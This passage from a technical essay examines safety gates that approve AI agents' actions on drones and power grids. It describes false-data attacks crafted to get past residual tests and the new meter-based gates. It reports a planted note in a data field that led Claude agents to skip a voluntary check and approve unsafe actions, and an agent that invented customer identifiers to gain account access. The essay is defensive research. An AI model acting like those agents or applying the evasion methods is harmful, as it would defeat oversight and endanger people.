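Running equipment during repairs can undo these gains. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a pair of devices, running without protection during month-long repairs added more than 50 times as much risk as the hidden failures did. Stopping the equipment during repairs added none, so a gate can avoid this risk by refusing flights until the anemometer is working again.

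The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Suppose it finds 90%, and the rest remain until the sensor is replaced after ten years. With yearly tests and the same failure rate of 2% a year, the average becomes

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The tenth of the failures that is missed contributes more than all the others combined. A technician can't detect a jammed bearing by holding the cups still and checking that the display shows zero, because a jammed bearing also produces a zero. In a better test, the technician turns the shaft with a motor at the speed that corresponds to 8 m/s, waits for the average to reach that value, and then submits a take-off request. If the gate approves it, there is a fault somewhere between the cups and the gate's decision.

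## When the agent and the gate rely on the same false data

Voting and residual tests need a second source of information, which a gate may not have. Suppose the drone company starts work at a new site without a mast and takes the wind speed from a public weather feed. The feed reports 4 m/s, but the true ten-minute average at 10 m is 8 m/s. As with the iced anemometer, the agent and the gate both read the same false value and agree that the flight can go ahead. The log shows two matching checks, but the second was bound to match the first because both used the same value.

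Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which the gate approves an unsafe action because it relies on the same false evidence as the agent. The risk depends on the evidence's provenance, meaning the sensors, channels and records it comes from. Here the agent and the gate used separate software and queries, but their evidence had the same provenance.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formal test for whether another report adds anything. If Θ is the true state, R the reports already received and Z a new report, then Z adds nothing when

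I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

This means that someone who already has R learns nothing more about the true state from Z. The gate's second query meets this condition. Bara also tested a program that treats such reports as independent. Language-model agents wrote reports on synthetic documents, and the program combined them into an estimate with a stated range of uncertainty. The range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports from the same source, because each report narrowed the range without making the estimate more accurate.

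Comparing reports doesn't show whether they share a source. Two anemometers on separate masts can both send "4 m/s", while a weather app, a forecast page and an agent's summary can describe one station's reading in three different ways. Bara tested a program that removes duplicates by grouping similar reports. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports presented the evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold. The gate therefore needs a record of where each reading came from.

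Using a different model for the second check helps less than using a different data source. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated agents that restart computing jobs, change access rights and perform similar tasks. Each action needed approval from two calls to small language models. The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed.

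| | Both calls use one source | One call uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The benefit disappears if the second source is bad too. When every source was out of date, two different models with an "independent" source still approved 41.4% of the unsafe proposals. Zheng and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit on questions about financial tables, where one model rejected every answer and the other did slightly worse with the correct table than with the corrupted one. An independent source helps only if the verifier can interpret it. A fixed wind rule meets this condition, since it can use readings from a second anemometer as easily as those from the first.

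Someone can also falsify a sensor feed deliberately. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), someone bet $119 that the temperature in Paris on April 15 would pass the equivalent of 64 °F, and made a profit of $21,398 when the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a spike. Police opened an investigation into possible tampering. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. However many programs queried the airport sensor, they would all have received the same reading. The betting site has since switched to a device at another Paris airport, so it still relies on a single source.

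### False data that fits together

A power grid has many more sensors than a drone site, so a single false reading tends to conflict with the others. Grid operators look for such conflicts with state estimation, a calculation that finds the condition of the whole grid that best fits all the readings. In its simplest form,

z = Hx + e

where x is the state of the grid, z is the list of readings, e is the measurement error, and H is a table of numbers, based on the grid's wiring, that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits z best, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. A large residual triggers a bad-data alarm.

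An attacker can avoid the alarm by changing several readings together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described this attack, which they had first published in 2009. The attacker picks a false shift c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. These are the changes that a real shift of c would have caused, so the estimate moves to x̂ + c. As *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) also explains, the residual does not change:

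(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The same trick works on two anemometers. Suppose one is at 10 m and the other at 60 m, where the wind should be 1.285 times as fast. When the wind at 10 m is 8 m/s, they read 8.0 and 10.3 m/s. Changing only the 10 m reading to 4.0 m/s would create an obvious mismatch, but an attacker who changes both, to 4.0 and 5.1 m/s, keeps the ratio right, so the readings pass the residual test.

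Liu and colleagues point out that the attack is difficult because the attacker has to know the grid's current configuration and control the right meters, many of which are in protected substations. But in a test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to plant a chosen false value for one part of the state. Their analysis used a simplified, linear model of power flow. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found the same weakness in the full, non-linear model. Residual tests may miss false readings that the grid could physically produce, even if the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the grid.

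### A simulated grid with a hidden true state

Xia studied what such an attack does to a safety gate. The test grid is a feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. It has 123 buses, or connection points, and 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. Solar power raises the voltage where it enters the feeder, so the operator sometimes caps how much an installation may export. An agent asks to raise the caps for a group of two to five installations, and the gate checks whether the voltage would stay within its limit everywhere on the feeder.

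Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. The upper limit is 1.05, or 5% above nominal. The highest voltage after the action would be between 1.0505 and 1.065 in the unsafe requests, and between 1.04 and 1.0495 in the safe ones.

One simulation represents the true grid, which only the scorer can access. The agent and the gate work with a second model, called the twin, which Xia built from the operator's records. In the main *TwinGridShield* experiment, by contrast, the gate and the scorer used the same model. The operator has five kinds of evidence:

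| Evidence | What it covers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own sensors | Voltage at the substation and regulators, power at four switches | 0.3% for voltage, about 1% for power |
| Solar telemetry, sent through cloud services | Output and voltage of each installation | 1% of capacity for output, 0.3% for voltage |
| Forecasts | Demand at each connection | 30% |
| Records | Wiring, phases and equipment settings | None unless a record is wrong |
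| Smart meters | Voltage at customers' connections | 0.3% fixed, plus 0.1% per reading |

The ordinary gate uses the first four. It estimates the current voltages, runs two bad-data tests, adds the voltage rise that the twin predicts for the action, and approves the action if every result is within the limit. Xia tested the gates across 1,654 requests with correct evidence, with false solar telemetry and with six kinds of record error. With correct evidence, the ordinary gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones.

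The attacker in the main test controls all the solar telemetry and knows the operator's model and measurements, but can't alter the operator's own sensors or the smart meters. The attacker therefore can't make every reading fit the false state perfectly, but this matters little because the feeder has so few other measurements. If an installation reports a false output, the estimator can account for most of the discrepancy by adjusting its estimate of nearby demand, because the demand forecast is often off by 30%.

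Engineers call a measurement critical if no other measurement can be used to check it. For the typical solar output reading, only about 1% of a false change shows up in the residual, the difference between the reading and the estimate. If an installation reports 100 kW too little, the estimate drops by about 99 kW, leaving a residual of about 1 kW.

The attacker therefore looks for the false readings that make the request appear safe while disturbing the residuals as little as possible. In the typical case, no reported solar voltage changed by more than 0.53%. The main bad-data statistic rose by 0.9, while an alarm would have required a rise of about 30. The ordinary gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, though it would have refused 99% of them with untampered telemetry.

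### Checking the claim against an independent meter

Xia's alternative gate keeps the ordinary checks and then tests the safety claim again with evidence the attacker does not control. It follows three rules.

The first rule is to check the claim itself. The claim is that the voltage after the action will be within the limit. For each smart meter j that it reads, the gate requires

y_j + Δv̂_j ≤ V_max + τ

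where y_j is the meter's voltage reading, Δv̂_j is the rise that the twin predicts at that point, V_max is the limit, and τ is an optional tolerance, set to zero in the main tests. The estimated voltage, which the attacker has shifted, does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the false telemetry puts a connection at 1.030, and the twin predicts that the action will add 0.015. The ordinary gate calculates 1.045 and approves the action. But a smart meter at the connection reads 1.041, so the independent check calculates 1.056, and the gate blocks it.

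The check also limits how bad an undetected violation can be. Let e_j be the meter's error, meaning its reading minus the true voltage, and let η_j be the most by which the predicted rise can be wrong. The true voltage before the action is y_j − e_j, and the action adds at most Δv̂_j + η_j. If the request passed the check, then

voltage after the action ≤ V_max + τ − e_j + η_j

If the meter reads 0.003 too low and the prediction can be off by 0.001, the voltage can reach at most 1.05 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 1.054, regardless of the solar telemetry. This bound applies only where the gate reads a meter, and only while the prediction error stays small.

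The second rule therefore covers which meters to read. Xia's gate reads up to four per request, at the points where the twin predicts the largest rise. If it instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, the attacker could keep the critical point off the list by lowering its estimate. When Xia chose the meters that way, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

The third rule covers errors in the twin. If the twin's records are wrong, the voltage rise it predicts may be wrong too, and measuring the voltage beforehand won't reveal the error. So the gate first carries out a half or a quarter of the action and compares the change at the meters with the change the twin predicted. A meter that always reads 0.3% low does so before and after, so that error cancels out when the gate calculates the change. The gate starts with half only if the voltage would stay within the limit even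 with a rise 1.5 times the predicted one.

| Gate | Unsafe approvals, false telemetry | Unsafe approvals, wrong phase label | False refusals, correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads the solar telemetry again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Compares smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
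| Checks the claim against smart meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Same, with a trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

A margin works like a guard band, but an attacker who knows its size can choose a false voltage that just passes the check. With a 1% margin, the gate refused every safe request but still approved 22% of unsafe ones under attack.

Reading the telemetry again does not help, because the attacker sends the same false values again. Ordinary faults show a similar pattern. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reports that retrying tool calls that timed out raised the success rate of the weakest of five agents from as little as 30% to 100%, but when the tool returned out-of-date data, success stayed at 30% or 40% whatever the remedy.

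The row for comparing meters with the estimate shows why the first rule matters. That gate reads the same smart meters but checks only whether their readings are consistent with the estimate. The attacker can confine the false shift to a few points and keep it small enough to look like meter error, so 58% of unsafe requests still pass. Near the limit, even a shift that small can change the gate's decision.

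The attack test included only 147 unsafe requests, so the true value of the 3.1% rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 7.3%. None of the approved requests exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The 22% false-refusal rate is high because the requests were so close to the limit. Without the trial step, the independent check refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% away.

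Adding meters makes the gate stricter. Going from one meter to sixteen cut the full gate's approvals of unsafe requests under attack from 19% to 0.2%. False refusals rose from 11% to 37%, because each added meter is another chance for a reading that is too high. More accurate meters reduce both errors. In the version without a trial step, reducing the fixed meter error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4% and false refusals from 36% to 9%.

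### Why adding the meters to the estimate helps less

Xia compared checking the four smart-meter readings directly with adding them to the state estimator, which already exists to combine readings. Both gates were adjusted to the same target false-refusal rate of 10%. Under attack, the estimator with the extra readings approved 32% of unsafe requests, and the direct check approved 8%. The direct check's rate is higher than 3% here because reducing false refusals required a more lenient tolerance.

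The estimator treats the smart meters as four more readings to reconcile with the rest. The solar telemetry has about the same stated accuracy and provides many more readings, so the estimate stays close to the false state. In the typical case, the smart meters moved the estimate only 16% of the way back towards the true state.

The estimator did much better when Xia set it to distrust all solar telemetry. Unsafe approvals fell to about 10%, which is not clearly different from 8%. However, the operator has to know in advance which channel to distrust and tune how much to distrust it. When only the requesting group's telemetry was false, this estimator beat the direct check by 8 percentage points, because it could use the accurate telemetry from the other installations. So the direct check is not always the better use of a meter. Its main advantages are that the operator doesn't have to identify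 a suspect channel and that an auditor can verify it with one addition and one comparison per meter.

### Attacks designed for the new gate

The attacker in these tests was trying to fool the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker target each gate in turn, knowing all its settings and which meters it would read, but not the readings. These new tests exposed a serious design mistake.

The twin calculated the effect of a request by adding it to the installation's reported output and capping the total at the installation's capacity. Suppose a 500 kW installation is producing 100 kW, and a request would add 300 kW. If the installation falsely reports an output of 480 kW, the twin calculates an increase of only 20 kW and predicts a tiny voltage rise. The gate adds that rise to a correct smart meter reading, so it underestimates the resulting voltage. In a new set of cases, the gate with independent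 meters and a trial step approved 87% of unsafe requests under this attack.

Xia fixed this by starting the calculation from the cap the operator had set instead of the output the installation reports. Attacks aimed at the repaired gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through by exploiting smaller weaknesses in the twin, compared with 11% for the attack aimed at the ordinary gate. The estimator with the added meters approved 78% of unsafe requests under attacks aimed at it. Most of the repaired gate's remaining failures were small, and 1.7% of requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5% got through.

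The 20% figure is a better guide than the 3.1% figure for an operator who expects a capable attacker. But it comes from a search through 18 candidate attacks per case, and a real attacker could find others.

### Errors in the records

The agent and the gate can share false evidence even if nobody attacks the grid, for example because a technician entered the wrong setting years ago. The table shows how often the ordinary gate and the full independent gate approved unsafe requests with each kind of record error.

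| Error | Ordinary gate | Independent gate |
|---|---|---|
| A solar installation is on a different phase from the one recorded | 42% | 12% |
| A line's impedance is 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| An installation's voltage control is off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| A voltage regulator's setting is one step off in the records | 14% | 1% |
| A capacitor bank is on but recorded as off | 0% | 0% |
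| A section gets its power from a different point than recorded | 0% | 0% |

The last two errors are large enough for the ordinary bad-data tests to catch. The gate then blocks 57% of safe requests in the capacitor case, and all of them in the switched-section case, until someone corrects the record.

Wrong phase labels are the hardest errors to catch. A feeder carries power on three phases, and each small installation connects to one of them. If an installation's label is wrong, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase. Smart meter readings are independent of the solar telemetry, but they don't fully solve the problem because the operator interprets them with the same phase records.

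The trial step can detect the error because the voltage changes on a phase where the twin predicted no change. But close to the limit, the gate often has room to try only a quarter of the action, and the discrepancy is hard to distinguish from meter noise. In 27% of the unsafe cases that the gate still approved, none of the meters it read was at a point that would exceed the limit.

### Agents that can check for themselves

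So far, the source of the request made no difference. Xia also tested three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as proposers. Each agent could run the state estimate, get a prediction from the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and try part of an action. Labels on the tool results showed where the data came from. The agent then approved, reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

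The agents did not fail like the ordinary gate. Xia had expected them to, because their tools gave them the same false estimate. The table compares the agents' violation counts without any gate to those of a simple script that trusts the estimate.

| Proposer | False telemetry (29 unsafe requests) | False telemetry and a planted note (29) | Wrong phase label (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting script | 29 | 29 | 13 |
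| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, the agents reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

Kraishan (2026) reports less encouraging results in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which ran six models through multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result made no difference. These models were older than Xia's, and Xia's agents had a labelled independent source to consult, so the results don't contradict each other.

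However, agents don't always use the evidence they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate the records. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs.

The planted note in Xia's test came from the company that manages the solar installations and said that verification was not required. After reading it, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the installations making the request and none where the twin predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus made no such mistake. Three violations are too few to rank the models, but they show that text in a data field can lead a model to skip a voluntary check.

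Putting the checking rules in the prompt did not reliably help. With wrong phase labels, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, while Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two, though chance could explain these changes. Even a script that followed the written rules exactly let through 6 of the 23 unsafe requests, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

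When Xia applied the independent gate to the agents' decisions, it blocked every violation that followed the note and all but one of those with wrong phase labels. In safe cases with correct evidence, the agents alone released only 68% to 76% of the requested solar power because they often reduced requests unnecessarily. Adding the gate lowered this by at most 4 percentage points. The trusting script with the gate released 96%. A proposer with no safety checks of its own can therefore get more done behind a good gate than a careful agent can, but it relies entirely on the gate for safety.

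### Voluntary and mandatory checks

These results don't show whether the gate helped because it was mandatory or because it checked more carefully than the agents. To separate these explanations, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate's checker as a tool. The checker issued a token for each action it accepted. The grid carried out whatever the agent submitted in the voluntary version, but only actions with a matching token in the mandatory version. The table shows violations among 164 unsafe requests.

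| Proposer | Voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Script that submits only verified actions | 11 | 11 |
| Script that never uses the checker | 72 | 0 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations, because the agents were already using the checker. Haiku called it in 93% of the voluntary episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Nearly all of their violations were actions that the checker had wrongly accepted, mostly because of phase labels, and it makes the same mistakes when it is mandatory. Chance could explain the slightly higher numbers in the mandatory column.

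The requirement matters when the proposer doesn't check. It stopped all 72 violations by the last script, but it also stopped every safe action, since the script never obtained a token. An operator can't be sure that an agent will keep checking after a model update or a new form of planted instruction. For the two Claude models, the requirement lowered safe solar release by 5 and 2 points, differences that could be due to chance. That is a small loss for protection against an agent that stops checking, but only a better checker can reduce the remaining errors.

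### How far the numbers apply

Xia's results come from one simulated feeder, and all the requests near the limit arose in one part of it. The simulation uses snapshots, so nothing changes between the meter reading and the action. Real smart meters can take minutes to return a reading, and a correct reading could be out of date by then if a cloud has moved away from the solar panels. The simulated meters' errors are also regular, unlike those of instruments that jam or lose their calibration.

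Every request was close to the limit, so an operator can't use the 3.1% or the 22% to predict how a gate will perform elsewhere. Ordinary traffic should be harder to attack, because a request that would end 5% over the limit needs a larger false shift to pass.

The agent tests used one family of models, 50 cases per condition and tools that Xia designed to make the independent source easy to find. The attackers didn't adapt to the agents' habits. An attacker who knew that agents tend to read the meters nearest to the request might have done better.

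The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over to other feeders than the percentages are, because re-reading a compromised channel will fail on any feeder. Zheng and colleagues also found a large benefit from independent sources in a different setting, but both studies used simulated faults.

### The three rules at the drone site

At the new site, the company could put up a portable mast with its own data logger and radio link, and the gate would read the mast directly. Suppose the weather feed reports 3.8 m/s and the mast reports 5.6 m/s, with the trip value still at 4.9 m/s. A gate that checks only whether the two readings agree to within 2 m/s would approve the flight. Under the first rule, the gate compares the mast reading with the trip value and blocks the flight.

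The check should also allow for a rise in the wind during the flight:

mast reading + expected rise ≤ trip value

If the mast reads 4.6 m/s and the expected rise is 0.5 m/s, the total is 5.1 m/s, and the gate blocks the action. The expected rise must not come from the feed, because a false forecast of calm weather could then hide the danger, just as a false solar output hid the voltage rise. The gate can instead use the recent trend at the mast or a fixed allowance.

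The second rule determines where to measure. If the drone will climb the exposed west side of a tower, the gate needs a reading from that side. It should get the location from the coordinates in the command it will forward to the autopilot. If the agent chooses the instrument, it may pick a sheltered one, just as Sonnet picked twelve meters in the wrong places. The gate also shouldn't select the stations where the feed reports the strongest wind, because a falsely low value would remove the most important station from the list.

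For the third rule, the drone can hover at 20 m before it climbs to 60 m. When the mast reads 4.5 m/s, the height formula predicts about 5.0 m/s at 20 m, and the 2 kg drone from the earlier example should tilt by about 4 degrees. If it tilts by 9 degrees instead, the wind at 20 m is about 7.9 m/s. The formula then predicts an average of about 9.2 m/s at 60 m, with gusts of about 13 m/s, so the drone should land.

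The hover is already a flight, so it needs its own approval. With Xia's factor of 1.5, the gate would use an average wind speed of 7.4 m/s at 20 m and gusts of about 10.4 m/s, which is within the drone's 12 m/s rating.

An error like the wrong phase label can also happen at the drone site. Suppose the gate looks up its wind mast in a site register, and someone has entered a mast from another site. The readings are recent, correct and untampered with, but they describe the wind at the other site. A second mast found through the same register could be at the wrong site too. The drone's tilt during the hover doesn't depend on the register, so it can expose the mistake if the winds at the two sites differ enough that day.

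## What happens after a refusal

If the drone tilts more than expected while hovering at 20 m, the gate should refuse the climb to 60 m. A refusal on the ground would require no further decision, but at 20 m the drone is still in the wind and using battery, so something has to decide what it does next.

A gate has five main responses to an unsafe request:

| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
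| Do nothing | The drone stays on the ground | In flight, the previous command stays in force |
| Wait and retry | The request runs again once the wind is below the restart value | Repeated attempts may meet an unusually low reading |
| Clamp the command to the nearest permitted value | A climb to 150 m becomes a climb to 120 m | The new command may not serve the same purpose |
| Replace it with a safe action | The drone lands instead of climbing | The replacement may be unsafe in the current state |
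| Escalate to a person | An operator measures the wind by hand | Nobody may answer in time |

In flight, "do nothing" can mean staying on a dangerous course. If a drone is flying towards a tower and the gate refuses a turn because it would cross the geofence, the drone keeps flying towards the tower. A language model also has no clock to time a wait, so Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a timed wait function on the server.

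### When clamping changes the command

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone agent in which a language model writes the whole mission as a list of tool calls and ordinary software carries them out. A safety layer checks each movement against a permitted height range and a geofence around the take-off point. If the height is out of range, the layer clamps it to the nearest limit. If the target is outside the geofence, the layer cancels the call and returns an error, and the model gets a limited number of chances to write a new plan.

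Treating the altitude limit and the fence differently makes sense. A drone sent to photograph a field from 150 m can do nearly the same job from 120 m. But flying to the nearest point inside the fence wouldn't get a parcel to a clinic outside it, and that point might be above a road.

But clamping a height can also go wrong. Suppose the maximum is 120 m:

- The agent plans to climb to 150 m and fly over a 130 m tower. After clamping, the drone flies into the tower.
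- The agent plans to climb to 150 m and then descend by 100 m. The drone ends up at 20 m instead of 50 m.
- The agent works in feet and writes 197 for a 60 m flight. Clamping sends the drone to 120 m, while a refusal would have exposed the mistake.

Clamping a value to the allowed limit is reasonable when the result is a weaker version of the same action and no later step depends on the original value. Lowering a speed usually meets both conditions, though a drone limited to 10 m/s can't fly home against a 12 m/s wind. The gate should check the clamped command against all its other rules and tell the agent the new value. If it returns only "success", the agent will plan its next step as if the drone were at the 150 m it requested.

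Uysal and colleagues tried 108 written instructions in a simulator, eight of them deliberate safety violations. They found that cancelled calls could end a mission. They describe patterns of behaviour rather than success rates, so their test doesn't show how often clamping spoiled a mission.

### Safe states in the air

Suppose the drone is at 60 m, 600 m downwind of its base, when the wind at that height rises to 14 m/s, above the drone's 12 m/s rating. The drone flies at 15 m/s through the air and uses at least 3.5% of its battery a minute.

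| Option | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Hold position at 60 m | The battery drains, and the wind may get stronger |
| Return at 60 m | The drone covers 1 m/s over the ground, and the trip takes 10 minutes and at least 35% of the battery |
| Descend to 20 m, then return | The wind is about 12 m/s, and the trip takes about 3 minutes and 20 seconds and 12% of the battery |
| Land immediately | The flight ends soon, but the drone may come down on a road, in water or on people |

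The third option looks best here, but only if there are no trees or buildings in the way at 20 m. These figures also don't include gusts or the time to descend.

If a drone's gate refused every movement in winds over 12 m/s, a drone already in the air could only hold position until its battery ran out, even though the same rule protects it before take-off. A crane has the same problem if its gate blocks all movement while a load is hanging in the wind.

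The rule therefore has to include the drone's current state:

```
if the wind is above the limit:
    on the ground                       -> refuse take-off
    in the last metres of a landing     -> finish the landing
    in the air, base within reach       -> descend and return
    in the air, base out of reach       -> land at the nearest surveyed site
```

The acceptable risk changes too. Before take-off, the rule based on the harm from each kind of error allowed a flight only when the probability of excess wind was below about 0.1%. In the air, refusing a return that would have worked may cause a crash. If wrongly refusing the return is as harmful as wrongly approving it, the threshold for approval rises to 50%.

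### Lufthansa 2904

A state-dependent rule works only if the system identifies the state correctly. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how an interlock delayed the braking.

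The aircraft had three ways to slow down, each with its own conditions:

| System | What it does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels on the wings rise and reduce lift | Both main landing gears are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The engines push against the direction of travel | Both main landing gears are compressed |
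| Wheel brakes | The wheels slow down | The wheels on both sides are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed |

Such conditions help keep these systems from operating in the air. According to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, the industry had believed that a thrust reverser opening in flight was dangerous mainly at low speed, until the investigation of a Lauda Air accident proved otherwise.

Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw airport in heavy rain as a cold front passed over. The crew had added 20 knots to their approach speed because other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind. The control tower's wind data were out of date. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

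The pilots banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched the runway first. The extra speed kept lift on the wings, which left too little weight on the left landing gear to compress it. According to an analysis from the University of Bielefeld, the tyres also skimmed over the water and did not spin fast enough to meet the wheel-speed conditions.

| Time after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
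|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 770 m | The right wheels touch down |
| 4 s | 1,113 m | The crew selects full reverse thrust, but nothing happens |
| 9 s | 1,525 m | The left landing gear compresses, and the interlock releases |
| 11 s | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully up |
| 14 s | 1,900 m | The engines reach full reverse thrust |
| 31 s | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

At the rate it was slowing, the aircraft would have needed about 310 m more to stop. It had covered 755 m in the nine seconds before the interlock released. The interlock required weight on the wheels, which the spoilers would have helped to produce by reducing the lift.

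The crew could not override the interlock. The investigators still mainly blamed the crew's decisions, because the pilots could have abandoned the landing. They also named the aircraft's design as a contributing factor and recommended that the manufacturer study a way to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, even when the interlock's conditions are not met.

The two Amazon drones that lost power in Oregon had the opposite fault, because their software registered a landing while they were still in the air. The A320's systems did not register one until nine seconds after its wheels first touched. Either mistake can cause a crash. Failing closed therefore needs separate definitions in the air and on the ground, since keeping the reversers shut is cautious in flight but dangerous on the runway.

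DroneServer addresses this problem by keeping the commands to land or return available when telemetry is old. These commands need no confirmation code, and the server never limits how often a client may send them. Cutting the motors requires a code because it would drop a flying drone.

The rule suits commands that are rarely worse than doing nothing, which excludes a command to deploy thrust reversers in flight, where they are dangerous. Even a landing command can do harm if a planted instruction makes the agent land the drone on a road. The autopilot could reduce that risk by choosing from a list of surveyed sites instead of accepting the agent's coordinates.

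### Agents that do not recover

A refusal can also leave the agent stuck. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes at an airline and a shop, using two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In a third of the episodes, the agent acted without a gate. In the others, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action, with or without the policy rules in its checking instructions. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and could try again.

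| Share of tasks, across models and settings | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no violation | 0% to 2.6% | 0% to 5.3% |
| Completed with a violation | 2.3% to 28.0% | 1.2% to 24.7% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the rate of safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. A single missed violation makes the whole episode unsafe. After a block, agents completed 21% of the simpler airline tasks and almost none of the complex shop tasks, and even those completions could include another violation. The verifier also increased token use, the amount of text the models process, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

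These results show that blocking actions did little to help these agents find a permitted alternative. They don't show that the gate made safe agents fail, because safe success was already close to zero without it.

Many violations involved invented identifiers. In one episode, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues suggest a coded check that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This provenance check doesn't depend on a model flagging a suspicious name.

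The researchers' gate also failed open, accepting the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a gate, and the results hardly changed when the researchers recalculated them with a hard stop instead. On a drone, though, this rule would let an agent carry out a forbidden action by proposing it three times.

Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on this single study and needs replication. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates, which did raise task success, were hand-written code, while Sah and colleagues had a small model check its own proposals.

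### Plans with a way out

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give the agent a route to follow after a block. First, a language model turns the written policy into formal rules, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks. For each request, a language model then writes a plan made of steps, conditions and branches. A proof program checks that:

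- every tool call meets that tool's requirements
- the plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end point
- every possible path through the plan obeys the policy

If a check fails, the model gets a description of the error and tries again, up to eight times. If the plan still fails, the agent uses the best partly verified version, with warnings about the rules that remain unproved.

The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. It may depart from the plan, but a separate monitor checks every call against the rules. Suppose the agent tries to cancel a booking without checking whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. The monitor blocks the cancellation and reports which check is missing. The agent runs that check, confirms that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights, and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation.

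He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative, with no policy violations. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models completed without a violation.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, best alternative | GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, best alternative | Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
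| Shop | 20.2% | 35.1% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 2.3% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

As with TwinGridShield, the result of zero violations is weak evidence, because the monitor enforced the same rules the researchers used to count violations. When they removed the monitor but kept the verified plans, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations in the airline tasks, so the plans alone did not keep the agent within the policy.

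Part of Soteria's lead also comes from other methods losing credit for violations. When violations were not counted, Opus completed 30.2% of the file tasks without safeguards and 18.6% with Soteria. In five repeated airline tests with a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a rule-based monitor averaged 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Planning was expensive in conversations too, with an airline task on GPT-5.4-mini costing 12.5 cents with Soteria and about 3 cents without safeguards.

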